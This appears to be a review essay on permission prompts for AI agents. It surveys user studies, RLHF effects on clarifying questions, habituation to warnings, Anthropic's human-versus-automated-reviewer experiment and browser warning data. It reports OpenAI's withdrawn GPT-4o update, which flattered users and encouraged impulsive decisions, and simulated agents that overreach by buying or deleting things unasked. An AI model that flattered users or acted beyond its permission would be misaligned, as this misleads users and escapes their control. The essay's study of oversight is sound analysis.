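When asked about AI agents, most people say they want to decide on actions with real consequences. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 US adults who don't work in software supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Beforehand, they answered eight questions about payments, purchases, messages, public posts, deletions and private data. In one, the assistant decides to permanently delete an old record the user didn't ask it to touch, and the question is "Should it delete it on its own?" Participants could answer "Do it automatically", "Ask me first" or "Never".

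Yan then asked 35 of the participants to set a standing rule for each of four kinds of action. Of the 140 rules, 114 required the assistant to ask first, 16 barred it from acting and 10 let it act freely. Thirty-one people chose "ask" for spending money, 31 for sending or publishing information, and 29 for deletion. Participants were most restrictive about private information, where 23 chose "ask", 10 chose "never" and 2 let the assistant read it automatically.

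Some of these people may have chosen "ask" because the categories were too broad for a fixed answer. A rule on deletion covered both throwing away a promotional email and permanently deleting a work timesheet. In 66 cases, a participant had given different answers to the two example questions in a category, and in 53 of those the participant chose an "ask" rule. No rule covered routine edits such as correcting the time of a calendar event, so the rules don't show whether people want to be asked about those.

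*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) was broader but gave less detail about individual actions. It surveyed 289 US adults who had used AI before, and each judged nine of 45 scenarios, one for each area of life. People were more willing to delegate communication and travel than mental health, physical health or professional work. In written answers, they often wanted the agent to do much of the work while they stayed involved, supervised it or kept the final decision.

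This is compatible with Yan's result on messages, since someone can let an agent write her emails and still want to approve them before they go out. It also fits earlier research that Wheeler and colleagues cite. For nearly half of the 844 work tasks in one study, workers wanted more human control than experts considered technically necessary.

People can want a say without wanting to approve every step. In *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025), seven of the eight people interviewed disliked agents that showed them only the finished result. But one interviewee said that if every step needed checking, "I'd rather do it myself".

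Zhou and colleagues then built a system that chooses when to ask. It weighs the time a user spends on a check against the time she and the agent would lose if they found an error later. In an experiment with 48 people from a university, 81% preferred these occasional checks to a single check at the end, while 15% preferred the single check. Average completion time fell from 265 to 229 seconds. Most participants (77%) disagreed that the checks disrupted their work.

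However, the simulated agent was unreliable, which made checking more valuable. At the error rates the researchers assumed for each step, about two thirds of tasks would contain a mistake, but in the experiment six out of seven did. The checks cut completion time by about 29% when the mistake came early and increased it by 4.5% when it came late. With a better agent, the checks would save less time and people might like them less. Participants also wanted fewer checks for tasks they considered trivial, such as adding groceries to a cart. None of them tried approving every step, so the 81% doesn't measure support for that.

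In Yan's study, participants who approved every action answered 18 prompts, while those who had set rules answered an average of 10.9. The two groups didn't differ reliably in how much effort they reported, how much in control they felt or how willing they would be to use the assistant. Yet the group with rules blocked 20 percentage points fewer of the actions that went beyond the task, such as buying an airport lounge pass. The ratings therefore reflected neither the extra prompts nor the weaker protection. With 34 and 35 people in the two groups, Yan could have missed a modest difference, and a session of about 11 minutes is too short to show irritation that builds up over weeks.

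### How ratings train a model

Companies also use ratings to train language models, so satisfaction can affect whether a model asks anything at all. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare possible replies, and developers train the model to produce the kind of reply that people prefer. A common assumption is that each reply has a score r, and that

chance that a rater prefers reply A to reply B = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

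Suppose a request is ambiguous. Reply A guesses what the user means and answers, while reply B is a clarifying question, which asks the user what she means. If 60% of raters prefer A, its score is higher by about 0.41. Developers then train the model to earn high scores, with a penalty for moving away from its original behaviour. If this training worked perfectly, the result would be

odds of a direct answer after training = odds before training × (0.6 / 0.4)^(1/β)

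where β sets the strength of the penalty. If β is 0.1 and the model originally asked half the time, it would now answer directly about 98% of the time. Real training is less exact, but a mild preference among raters can become a strong habit in the model.

Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect that raters prefer direct answers to clarifying questions. A rater normally sees the conversation so far and ranks possible next replies. A direct answer looks complete even if it rests on a wrong guess, whereas the value of a question depends on a later reply that the rater never sees. They present this as speculation and didn't measure it. *STaR-GATE* (2024) provides some indirect support by citing a 2023 study by Shaikh and colleagues that linked RLHF to fewer attempts to ask follow-up questions.

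As a remedy, Zhang and colleagues propose letting the conversation continue before raters judge it. Each rater answers the clarifying question, sees the model's next reply and then decides whether it gave them what they wanted. The method favours whichever first reply satisfies the most raters, and a tie goes to the direct answer so that the model doesn't learn to ask needlessly.

The researchers tested this on short factual questions, many of which had several correct answers depending on how the question was interpreted. Other language models simulated the users. The researchers first trained three models on examples of both direct answers and clarifying questions, then trained them further on judgments of the longer conversations. They scored the models using F1, which rewards finding all the correct answers without adding wrong ones.

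| Model | Share of requests where it asked first, before and after the further training | F1 score before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 12% → 56% | 21.3 → 24.3 |
| Llama 3 | 40% → 57% | 28.2 → 29.1 |
| Gemma | 43% → 61% | 20.3 → 24.6 |

All three models asked more often and scored better, even though ties favoured direct answers. They were still poor at choosing when to ask. The Llama 2 model's decisions about answering directly were right 62% of the time, compared with 55% for random choices.

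In a separate comparison, Zhang and colleagues trained two versions of each of three models, all of which always asked a question first. They trained one version with scores from a system trained on 3.8 million comparisons of single replies, and the other according to whether the later answer was correct. The second version scored 4 to 6 points higher for all three models. This shows that ratings of single replies are a poor way to pick out useful questions, but not that human raters prefer direct answers, because both versions asked every time.

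### Rating the whole conversation

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, applied a similar idea to longer conversations and then tested the result on real people. Their training method simulates how a conversation might continue after each possible reply, with a language model playing the user. It then scores the reply by

average over the simulated continuations of (task success − length penalty + engagement)

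The length penalty grows with the amount of text the user has to read and write. Another language model scores engagement from 0 to 1.

In one example, a user wants a function that splits a text file into words. Reply A provides code immediately, but the code also removes common words, which the user didn't request. Reply B asks about the details first. A model judging helpfulness from the reply alone rated A as more helpful. A test of whether the reply solved the task gave both zero, because A's code was wrong and B contained none. When Wu and colleagues scored the simulated conversations that followed, B scored much higher.

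In the CollabLLM user study, 201 online workers wrote a blog post, a story or a personal statement with one of three assistants. CollabLLM's users were 17.6% more satisfied and spent 10.4% less time than users of the original model. The third assistant was the original model with an instruction to ask questions. Its users took about 6% longer than users of the original model without that instruction, and one complained that it asked "the same questions over and over". Satisfaction therefore depended on whether the questions were useful, and a longer view of satisfaction favoured a model that asked good ones.

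However, the training didn't use real users' ratings, and its engagement score measured how interactive a conversation was. Wu and colleagues therefore built some of the preference for asking into the reward. The longer horizon also seemed to matter, since the same reward components worked less well when applied only to the immediate reply. The model also learned to ask too much. In a test on other questions, it asked for clarification on 53% of ambiguous ones, up from 16% for the original model, and on 28% of clear ones, up from 10%.

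Clarifying questions can please users without improving the answer much. In an experiment reported in *Is That Clear?* (2026), people who answered such questions were more satisfied and felt less need to double-check the response, which is an advantage only if the response is right. They rated its usefulness at 5.6 on average, compared with 5.4 for people who weren't asked, a difference that could be due to chance.

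### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is OpenAI's account of how this happened.

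Part of the cause was a new reward signal in training, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies. OpenAI says this signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes prefer a reply that agrees with them. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had kept sycophancy in check. It called this an early assessment, and the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, so the new signal may not have been the main cause.

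OpenAI's usual evaluations looked good before the release, but none of the ones it used to decide whether to launch measured sycophancy. The small number of users in an A/B test also seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because users had responded well. It later described this decision as "the wrong call".

The A/B test was very unlikely to expose the problem because it relied on some of the same evidence as the training. OpenAI's A/B tests look at thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side preferences and usage. If people click thumbs-up on flattery, a model that has learned to flatter from those clicks will also do well in a test that counts them. This is an example of Goodhart's law. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes OpenAI's first post on the episode, in which the company said it had "focused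 too much on short-term feedback".

The company finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it had concluded from usage, internal signals and user feedback that the model was misbehaving, and it changed the model's instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. User feedback had helped cause the problem and then helped reveal it. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and any of them could notice flattery in an ordinary conversation.

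Afterwards, OpenAI promised to treat problems such as sycophancy, deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process, give more weight to its expert testers and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release.

The episode shows that a company can rely on favourable user ratings and make a decision it regrets, even when its own staff have doubts. The update didn't remove any confirmation prompts or let the model act without permission. The episode is weaker evidence about removing a useful prompt, because users would be less likely to notice and report the resulting harm.

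### From answers to permission

What people say about prompts can differ from what they do when one appears. In 56 cases in Yan's experiment, participants had said that the assistant should never take an action but had then set a rule that made it ask. They approved the action in 24 of those cases. Seeing the details may have changed their minds, or they may have gone along with the assistant, and we can't tell which from Yan's data. The bank account and messages were also fictional, so nothing real was at stake. A company that looked only at the clicks might conclude that it didn't need to ask, even though the surveys alone would lead it to keep asking.

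The research on clarifying questions has a different limitation, which is that clarifying questions are not permission requests. The user's answer to a clarifying question often improves the result she gets a minute later. In the test set that Zhang and colleagues used, 60% of the questions were ambiguous, so there was often something to clarify. When an agent asks permission to run a harmless command and the user approves, the request only delays the result.

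Judging whole conversations would therefore reward clarifying questions much more than permission requests, whose benefits are rare and may appear only after the conversation ends.

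## Experiments on whether people notice a dangerous request

A permission request prevents harm only if the person answering it notices that something is wrong and says no. Researchers have tested whether people do this with licence agreements, software installations and phone apps, and in 2026 Anthropic tested it with a coding agent's commands. The share of dangerous requests that people caught ranged from about one in eight to almost nine in ten, depending on how often prompts appeared, what people knew to look for and whether the dialog forced them to slow down.

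### How habituation works

Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, describe a standard explanation of habituation. When people first see a warning, they form a mental model of it. They automatically compare later warnings with that model, and if one seems to match, they rely on the model and pay less attention to the screen. Attention partly recovers after a break or when the warning looks different.

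Habituation is largely unconscious, so it differs from deciding that prompts aren't worth reading, which Herley thought was often a sensible choice. Both lead people to click "yes" without looking, so we can't tell from an approval alone which happened. Vance and colleagues list eleven earlier studies of habituation to security warnings, seven of which only inferred it from people's behavior. In one of them, 81% of participants ignored a warning about a download, and 56% of those people later blamed their daily exposure to warnings. This is weak evidence of habituation, because people aren't always right about why they did something.

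Researchers can measure attention to warnings more directly. Brain scans can show whether the areas that process images respond less to a warning on repeated viewings, and eye trackers can count how many points on the warning people look at. Researchers can also change the content of a familiar dialog and count how many people notice.

In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues scanned people's brains as they saw repeated warnings. Activity in the visual areas dropped sharply the second time people saw a warning and kept falling after that. It fell substantially less when the warnings were polymorphic, meaning that their appearance changed.

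Vance and colleagues then scanned 15 people on five consecutive days and tracked their eyes. Each day the participants saw 20 warnings that always looked the same and 20 that varied, four times each, mixed with pictures of ordinary software. The variations included a red background, a warning symbol and a jiggling animation. The average number of points participants looked at fell from 9.1 on the first day to 7.35 on the fifth. Attention partly recovered overnight, and it declined more slowly for the warnings that varied. The sample was small, though each person viewed hundreds of warnings. Participants only rated how serious each warning was, so the experiment couldn't show whether losing attention leads to worse decisions.

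### Three weeks of app permissions

To test how people decide on permission requests, Vance and colleagues built an app store and told students that somebody else ran it. Each weekday for three weeks, the students chose three apps, installed them on their own Android phones and ranked them. Before each installation, the store listed the permissions that the app supposedly required. The researchers told the students to reject any app that requested permission to charge their credit card, delete their photos, record from the microphone at any time or sell their browsing data. Students had to pass a quiz on this list before they started, and the researchers warned them in the instructions that they could lose their course credit if they reviewed too many dangerous apps.

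The 102 students in the analysis saw an average of 4.74 permission warnings per weekday. About 37% of the warnings contained a forbidden permission. For 55 students the warning always looked the same, while for the other 47 it changed each time, using 16 designs that the store introduced in sets of four.

| Warning | Risky apps rejected at the start | Risky apps rejected after three weeks |
|---|---|---|
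| Always looked the same | 87% | 55% |
| Changed its appearance | 87% | 76% |

Changing the appearance therefore preserved much of the students' caution, but not all of it. The researchers also fitted a statistical model of how the odds of rejecting a risky app changed with each warning a student had seen. For the unchanging warning, it was

odds after n warnings = starting odds × e^(−0.027 × n)

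so the odds halved about every 26 warnings. With the changing design, they halved about every 58.

At least part of the decline probably came from inattention, because a new background colour or animation slowed it without giving the students any information about the risk. Some of the decline may also have come from learning, since a student who installs a risky app and sees nothing bad happen has some reason to worry less about the next one.

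The experiment suggests that people can start to miss dangerous requests even when they see only about five prompts a day. We can't tell from it how long a changing design would help a developer who uses a coding agent, because the average student saw about 71 warnings in three weeks and a developer may see more than that in a day. The study also lost 32 of its original 134 participants, and those who stayed may have been more conscientious than average.

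### Habits from other dialogs

People may not pay attention to a prompt even the first time they see it, because it resembles others they have learned to accept. *Trained to accept?* (2010), a field experiment by Böhme and Köpsell, tested this on 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. The researchers varied three features of a consent dialog's presentation to make 12 versions. If they divided the users evenly, each version reached more than 6,000 people, far more than most laboratory studies could recruit.

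In this experiment, polite wording and button labels that pointed to a voluntary decision made people less likely to consent, although research in social psychology suggests that people are more likely to agree to a polite request. Böhme and Köpsell concluded that politeness probably had a small positive effect, but that the habit of accepting licence agreements outweighed it. Software users constantly meet these agreements and must accept them to continue. The more the consent dialog looked like one, the more readily people accepted it without thinking. Böhme and Köpsell looked at how long people took and whether they opened the online help to separate considered answers from automatic ones.

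Changing the dialog's appearance therefore changed people's answers, but it may not have restored their attention. Some people may have read both versions equally carefully but only realised they could refuse when a button presented the choice as voluntary.

MeasuringU's *Do Users Read License Agreements?* similarly says that people skip licence agreements because they can't use the software without accepting. It quotes a paper from the same conference series in which more than half of users spent under eight seconds on a notice, too little time to read it all. A developer is in a similar position if her agent can't finish the task unless she approves a command. She may approve it because she sees no practical alternative, and a more noticeable dialog wouldn't give her one.

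### Dialogs that force attention

Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues (2013), in *Your Attention Please*, tested whether a dialog could make people look at the most important information in it. Some of their designs only highlighted that information. Others also disabled the risky button until the user waited a few seconds or did something, such as swiping the mouse across the text or retyping it. Users could always cancel immediately.

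In the first experiment, online workers thought they were reviewing three games. The researchers secretly ran the third game's website, which displayed what looked like a Windows dialog asking to install Microsoft's Silverlight plugin. For about half of the 2,277 people who reached this dialog, it listed the publisher as "Microsoft Corporation". For the rest, it listed "Miicr0s0ft Corporation", with an extra i and zeros in place of two o's. Afterwards, the researchers asked people to pick the publisher from a list.

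The results for four of the twelve designs were as follows:

| Dialog | Installed from "Microsoft" | Installed from "Miicr0s0ft" | Installed from "Miicr0s0ft" and couldn't identify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 63% | 61% | 51% |
| Publisher in yellow on black | 65% | 39% | 32% |
| Animated highlight and five-second wait | 60% | 31% | 15% |
| User must retype the publisher's name | 60% | 32% | 8% |

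With the plain dialog, people were about as likely to install the suspicious software as the genuine software. The waiting and retyping designs roughly halved suspicious installations and hardly affected genuine ones, as a good prompt should. A prompt that just discouraged people from installing anything would have reduced both.

When people had to retype the publisher's name, 24% installed the suspicious software even though they could later identify its publisher. In pilot tests, people who did this often said they felt safe because they had antivirus software. So even a dialog that gets people's full attention can fail if they misjudge the danger or expect something else to protect them.

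In the second experiment, which is closer to an agent's permission request, the third game asked for access either to a harmless website cookie or to every file on the computer. With the plain dialog, 57% of people allowed the cookie and 51% allowed access to all their files. When people had to wait ten seconds, the figures were 24% and 19%. The ten-second wait put people off harmless requests about as much as dangerous ones. However, the experiment had only 573 participants across all versions, and most differences between the designs were too small to distinguish from chance.

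The third experiment studied habituation. Its 872 participants had five minutes to answer as many copies of a dialog as they could. At first only the "yes" button worked, and a line of text showed how many dialogs they had answered. Partway through, the "no" button became active and the text changed to an instruction to press it to finish early. Payment was the same either way, so participants had a good reason to press "no" if they noticed the change.

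Only 14% of participants who saw the plain dialog responded the first time the new message appeared. The best design that used colour alone reached about 20%. Designs that made people wait or act got immediate responses from between 44% and 74%, and retyping worked best. A separate group saw the plain dialog only 22 times before the change, and 13% of them responded immediately. About twenty repetitions were enough to make most people miss a changed message, at least when they were hurrying through a task with nothing at risk. Bravo-Lillo and colleagues note that the slower designs may have had an unfair advantage, because annoyed participants had more reason to try the "no" button.

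Yellow on black worked well when people saw it once, but added little after repetition. The designs that still worked after repetition took longer to use. Swiping added three to four seconds to each dialog even after people had practised, which would amount to five to seven minutes a day for a developer who answers a hundred prompts. Retyping took longest, and the researchers expected people to find it "quite annoying". The most effective changes to a prompt are therefore likely to lower its ratings, so a team that has to raise those ratings may keep a quick prompt that people ignore or remove the prompt entirely. Varying the appearance may conflict less with satisfaction, because it needn't make people wait.

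### Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers

In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment on permission prompts in Claude Code, as part of its case for making an automated reviewer the default. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not what was being measured. Once per session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it. Anthropic then checked how its automated reviewer handled the same commands.

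Testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%, and the automated reviewer blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that the reviewer blocked 800 commands that people approved, while people blocked six that the reviewer allowed. The other numbers follow by subtraction:

| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tester blocked** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
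| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The gap is far too large to be due to chance. The table also shows that the testers would have added little as a second check. Requiring approval from both the tester and the automated reviewer would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the reviewer alone.

Testers caught only 5% of the dangerous commands that the model reviewer allowed, compared with 15% of those it blocked. Perhaps some commands looked more dangerous than others to both people and the model.

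Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the reviewer's rate stayed flat. This looks like habituation, but some of the drop may occur because the people who reach 50 prompts are the ones who click fastest, and they might have approved the command early on too. Anthropic could have ruled this out by randomizing when each tester saw the dangerous command, but its account doesn't say whether it did.

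Even if habituation caused the whole decline, it would explain only a small part of the failure. People approved about 83% of dangerous commands early in a session, before they had seen many prompts. They may have brought habits from other software, as Böhme and Köpsell's users apparently did, or they may not have understood the commands. They may also have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real damage. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations, and each would need a different remedy.

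### How far the result applies to developers

The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had little to lose, which can make people much less careful. Bravo-Lillo and colleagues describe an earlier banking experiment that showed people increasingly alarming signs of danger. Two thirds of those playing a role ignored every sign, compared with one third of those using their own passwords. If having something at stake also halved the approvals in Anthropic's experiment, people would catch about 57% of dangerous commands. Human review would then be much more effective than it appeared, though still much less effective than the automated reviewer. This is only a rough guess, since it relies on a different kind of task. But the testers also knew that someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful than developers working alone.

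It's also unclear how well the testers represent developers. They are described as "paid professional testers" in Anthropic's article, but as "paid developers" in the caption of the chart that Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, describes on his blog. Professional testers may know less about shell commands than the engineers who use Claude Code every day.

Each session contained only one dangerous command, and nobody had told Anthropic's testers to expect one. That made the task harder than in some other experiments. In Vance and colleagues' experiment, for example, students knew that some permissions were forbidden and saw them in more than a third of warnings. Anthropic's experiment resembles real work in this way, though harmful commands are probably even rarer there. But the command was "clearly dangerous", and a developer might find a subtle one much harder to recognise.

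A catch rate also needs to be weighed against false alarms. A reviewer that blocked every command would have caught all 1,053, but would have been unusable. Bravo-Lillo and colleagues addressed this by giving some people a genuine request and others a suspicious one. Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers or the reviewer stopped harmless commands in this experiment, so the 89% alone can't show that the reviewer has good judgment. It also doesn't say how many different dangerous commands it used. If there were only a few, the reviewer's result would depend heavily on which ones were chosen, however many people took part.

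Anthropic designed the comparison when it was about to make the reviewer the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. That doesn't mean the numbers are wrong, but the company chose the tasks, commands and people, and each choice could have affected the size of the gap. Press coverage doesn't independently confirm the results. Help Net Security's *Anthropic to put AI in charge of reviewing Claude Code actions*, for example, repeats the company's numbers without testing them.

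Willison pointed out that, on Anthropic's figures, the reviewer would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands. The AI safety company Apollo Research separately attacked the reviewer with synthetic examples, and the reviewer's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Apollo designed these attacks to find weaknesses, so neither figure estimates how often the reviewer fails in normal use. No people reviewed the same attacks for comparison.

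The experiment also compared the reviewer with people clicking through a stream of prompts, not with people reviewing carefully. Vance and colleagues' students rejected 87% of risky apps at the start, when the list of forbidden permissions was fresh in their minds. That figure isn't directly comparable to the reviewer's 89%, because "delete your photos" is much easier to understand than a shell command, but it does suggest that people can review well if they know what they're looking for. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that customers depend on.

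In an independent experiment by Yan, people who approved every action stopped more overreach than people who had set rules in advance. This doesn't contradict Anthropic's result, because Anthropic compared people with a model rather than with preset rules. Per-action approval may work better than rules when prompts are few and easy to understand, but worse than an automated reviewer when there are many prompts and they contain code.

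### Asking only about flagged actions

A possible compromise is to ask the user only about actions that an automated reviewer flags, as Visual Studio Code does. The user would see far fewer prompts, and each would be more likely to matter. At Gusto, one of Anthropic's customers, the automated reviewer blocked at least one action in about 10% of sessions. If it had asked the user about those actions instead, about 90% of sessions would have had no prompts.

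Research on habituation gives some reason to expect people to pay more attention to these prompts. Vance and colleagues cite a 2014 study by Bravo-Lillo's group in which showing a dialog more often cut the share of people who immediately noticed a change to a third. In their own field experiment, students were more likely to reject a risky app after at least a day without warnings. A flagged prompt could also explain why the model flagged the command as dangerous, which would help users who can't tell from the code.

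However, asking the user can also undo a correct block. If the model flags 89% of dangerous commands and users then refuse a share h of those, the overall catch rate is

catch rate = 0.89 × h

In Anthropic's experiment, testers refused 15% of the dangerous commands that the reviewer model blocked. If the model asked users about the commands it flagged instead of blocking them, and users refused dangerous ones at the same rate, about 13% of all dangerous commands would be stopped. If users refused 87%, as students did at the start of the app experiment, about 77% would be stopped. Asking users cannot stop more than the 89% that the model stops by blocking commands itself, but it lets users approve harmless commands that the model would have blocked by mistake.

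How careful users would be probably depends on how often the model is wrong. If one action in 10,000 is harmful, as in the earlier example, and the model flags it along with 1% of harmless actions, about 100 of every 101 flagged actions would be harmless. A developer who now sees a hundred prompts a day would see about one, but she would usually be right to approve it and might learn to do so automatically. The students in Vance and colleagues' study became less careful with about five warnings a day, even though more than a third of those warnings were for something risky.

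Anthropic's experiment didn't include a group who saw only flagged commands, so we can't tell from it which of these effects would be stronger. A direct test would randomly assign developers to review every command, review only flagged ones, or let the model block commands by itself. It would plant the same dangerous commands in each group and count how many got through and how many harmless ones were stopped. Until someone runs such a test, the 13.6% is a reason to doubt the value of long streams of routine prompts, but it is weak evidence about a rare prompt that comes with a specific warning.

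## Usage data from browser warnings and phone permissions

Browser makers can measure how users respond to real warnings without running experiments. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) reports responses to about 25 million Chrome and Firefox warnings in May and June 2013, using data from people who had agreed to share usage statistics. The click-through rate is the share of warnings after which users continued to the page instead of leaving.

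Both browsers warned users about sites that Google had listed for spreading malware (harmful software) or phishing. They also showed the certificate warnings that Herley discussed. These can mean that an attacker is intercepting the connection, but they often appear because a site is set up badly.

| Warning | Click-through rate in Firefox | Click-through rate in Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
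| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Certificate | 33.0% | 70.2% |

The malware and phishing rates are more informative than an agent's approval rate because Google's list contained very few false alarms, so nearly everyone who turned back avoided a dangerous site. The catch rate was therefore between 77% and 93%, compared with 13.6% for the testers in Anthropic's experiment.

Browser warnings differ from the prompts developers see in ways that probably matter. Chrome installations that showed any malware warnings showed about three each in a month, while a developer may answer a hundred prompts in a day. The warnings also filled the whole page and advised the user to leave. She usually loses little by leaving, since she can often find what she wants on another site, whereas a developer who refuses a command may not be able to finish her task.

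Akhawe and Felt's data are also a reason to be cautious about laboratory results. In earlier laboratory studies, 55% to 80% of participants clicked through certificate warnings much like Firefox's, compared with 33% of users in the field. In one of those studies, 46% of participants said they continued because they felt safe in the laboratory or wanted to complete the task. Firefox had also changed the warning's wording since then, so the laboratory setting may not explain the whole difference. Still, the comparison is another reason to doubt how far Anthropic's result applies to developers.

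Technical skill may make people less cautious. Linux users clicked through 34.8% of Firefox's phishing warnings, compared with 8.9% for Windows users, although Linux offers no extra protection against phishing. But Linux users were less likely than Windows users to click through Chrome's malware warning.

### Why Chrome users ignored certificate warnings

The 37-point gap between the browsers' click-through rates for certificate warnings shows that people don't inevitably ignore such warnings, but part of the gap has nothing to do with how careful users were. Chrome didn't let users bypass the warning on certain important sites, such as PayPal, so the study left those warnings out. If Chrome users would always have turned back on those sites, leaving them out could account for up to 15 points. Firefox also remembered a user's decision to trust a site, while Chrome showed the warning again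 on every visit. Someone who turned back from one site and visited another nine times despite its warning would have a click-through rate of 50% in Firefox and 90% in Chrome. Firefox's measured rate also came from only 10,976 warnings in a test version of the browser.

Firefox users had to click three times to continue and Chrome users only once, but Akhawe and Felt doubted that the extra clicks mattered much. Of the Firefox users who made the first two clicks, 84% made the third. Chrome's malware warning took more clicks to bypass than Firefox's, yet more people bypassed it.

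Chrome's developers briefly showed their users a version of Firefox's warning to see how much the design mattered. Felt, Ainslie and colleagues (2015) report in *Improving SSL Warnings* that the share of warnings users heeded rose from about 30% to 44%. They attribute a third to a half of the gap between the browsers to design.

Akhawe and Felt also found signs of fatigue. Untrusted issuers were the most common certificate problem in Chrome, causing 56% of certificate warnings, and users clicked through 82% of those warnings. Expired certificates caused 18%, and users clicked through 57% of those. Users also clicked through the untrusted-issuer warning faster. However, the expired-certificate warning may simply be more surprising, since it can appear on a site that worked the day before.

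### A warning that is harder to dismiss

Felt, Ainslie and colleagues then redesigned Chrome's certificate warning so that people would understand it or, failing that, turn back. They removed the technical terms and tested the new text in short online surveys. One question asked whether ignoring the warning while checking email might let malware onto the computer or let a hacker read the email. The share who correctly chose the hacker rose from 38% with the old text to 49% with the new one, which is no better than guessing between the two answers.

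The new design made the button for leaving bright blue and hid the link for continuing behind the word "Advanced". The researchers assigned users of test versions of Chrome to different warnings, with more than 4,000 warnings in each group:

| Text | Design | Warnings heeded |
|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 30.9% |
| New | Old | 32.1% |
| New | New | 58.3% |

When Google released the new warning to everyone in August 2014, the share of warnings that users heeded rose from 37% to 62%. It was still 61% several months later, so novelty can't explain much of the improvement.

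These users turned back more often but didn't understand the danger much better. The researchers couldn't tell real attacks from false alarms so, like the ten-second wait in Bravo-Lillo and colleagues' experiment, the new design may have put people off harmless sites as much as dangerous ones.

Google judged its redesigned Chrome certificate warning by how many people heeded it, and kept a version that took more effort to bypass, so companies don't always make prompts easier to get past. Google also monitored complaints, and at the time of the study had seen none from people who couldn't find the link to continue. But most users saw no more than one certificate warning a month, so the extra effort had little chance to affect their overall opinion of Chrome. This makes the case weak evidence about prompts that appear many times a day.

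Google also worked to reduce false alarms. In *Improving SSL warnings*, a talk on the same project, Felt set the goal of warning people only when they are under attack. She listed wrong computer clocks, antivirus software and the login pages of public wifi networks among the causes of false warnings. Fixing such causes reduces interruptions without reducing protection, although it takes more work than deleting the warning.

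### Chrome's quieter notification requests

A website can ask for permission to send notifications, which are messages that appear on a user's screen even when the site isn't open. In March 2020 these requests made up 74% of all permission prompts in Chrome. Bilogrevic, Engedy and colleagues (2021), in *Shhh...be quiet!*, analysed more than 800 million responses from over 300 million Chrome users. People granted 10% of the requests on desktop computers and 21% on Android phones. The averages per user were slightly different:

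| Response | Desktop | Android |
|---|---|---|
| Granted | 12% | 23% |
| Denied | 15% | 54% |
| Closed without answering | 37% | 19% |
| Ignored | 36% | 3% |

On a desktop computer, people could keep reading while the request was on the screen, but on Android the request blocked the page until they responded. This probably explains why people denied so many more requests on Android.

Notifications were among the most common complaints Chrome's developers received. In response, they designed a quieter permission request, which appears as a small crossed-out bell icon on desktop and a thin bar on Android. Notifications stay blocked unless the user clicks the request to allow them.

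In September 2019 the developers tested several quiet designs on random samples of people using a test version of Chrome. Everyone in these groups saw the quiet version on every site, and the share of requests they granted fell by 79% to 98%, depending on the design. A quiet request therefore had almost the same effect as a refusal, perhaps because some people cared too little about notifications to click on an icon and others didn't notice it.

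Google therefore limited the quiet version to certain users and sites. Chrome showed it to users who had selected it in the settings or had denied three requests in a row within 28 days. Chrome also used it on sites where an unusually large share of the visitors who answered had said no. Microsoft took the same code and made the quiet version the default on all websites in its Edge browser.

Bilogrevic and colleagues tested Chrome's selective approach in a ten-day A/B test with more than 40 million users, again comparing averages per user:

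| | Ordinary request only | Quiet version in selected cases |
|---|---|---|
| Desktop: granted | 10.0% | 9.8% |
| Desktop: denied | 14.5% | 11.5% |
| Desktop: ignored | 39.6% | 44.4% |
| Android: granted | 20.1% | 19.1% |
| Android: denied | 56.1% | 38.5% |
| Android: ignored | 4% | 20% |

The test counted as a success because people denied fewer requests and ignored more, while the share granted hardly changed. These measures stood in for annoyance, since a survey after each request would have interrupted people again. On Android, an average user who received 100 requests would have denied about 18 fewer and granted one fewer.

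However, the ignore rate includes both people who were happy not to be interrupted and people who would have said yes but missed the icon. The grant rate helps to separate them and served as a check on the gain in convenience, because a large fall would suggest that many people were missing requests they wanted. Some websites may have lost more than the user averages show, since the average grant rate per site on Android fell from 29.8% to 27.1%, a relative drop of about 9%.

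Chrome also still showed the ordinary request to 30% of the people who would otherwise have seen the quiet one because of the site's record. This let Google check whether visitors still rejected the site's requests, and remove the site from its list if they didn't. Without this group, Google would have seen responses only to the quiet version, which people rarely accept.

### Predicting the user's answer

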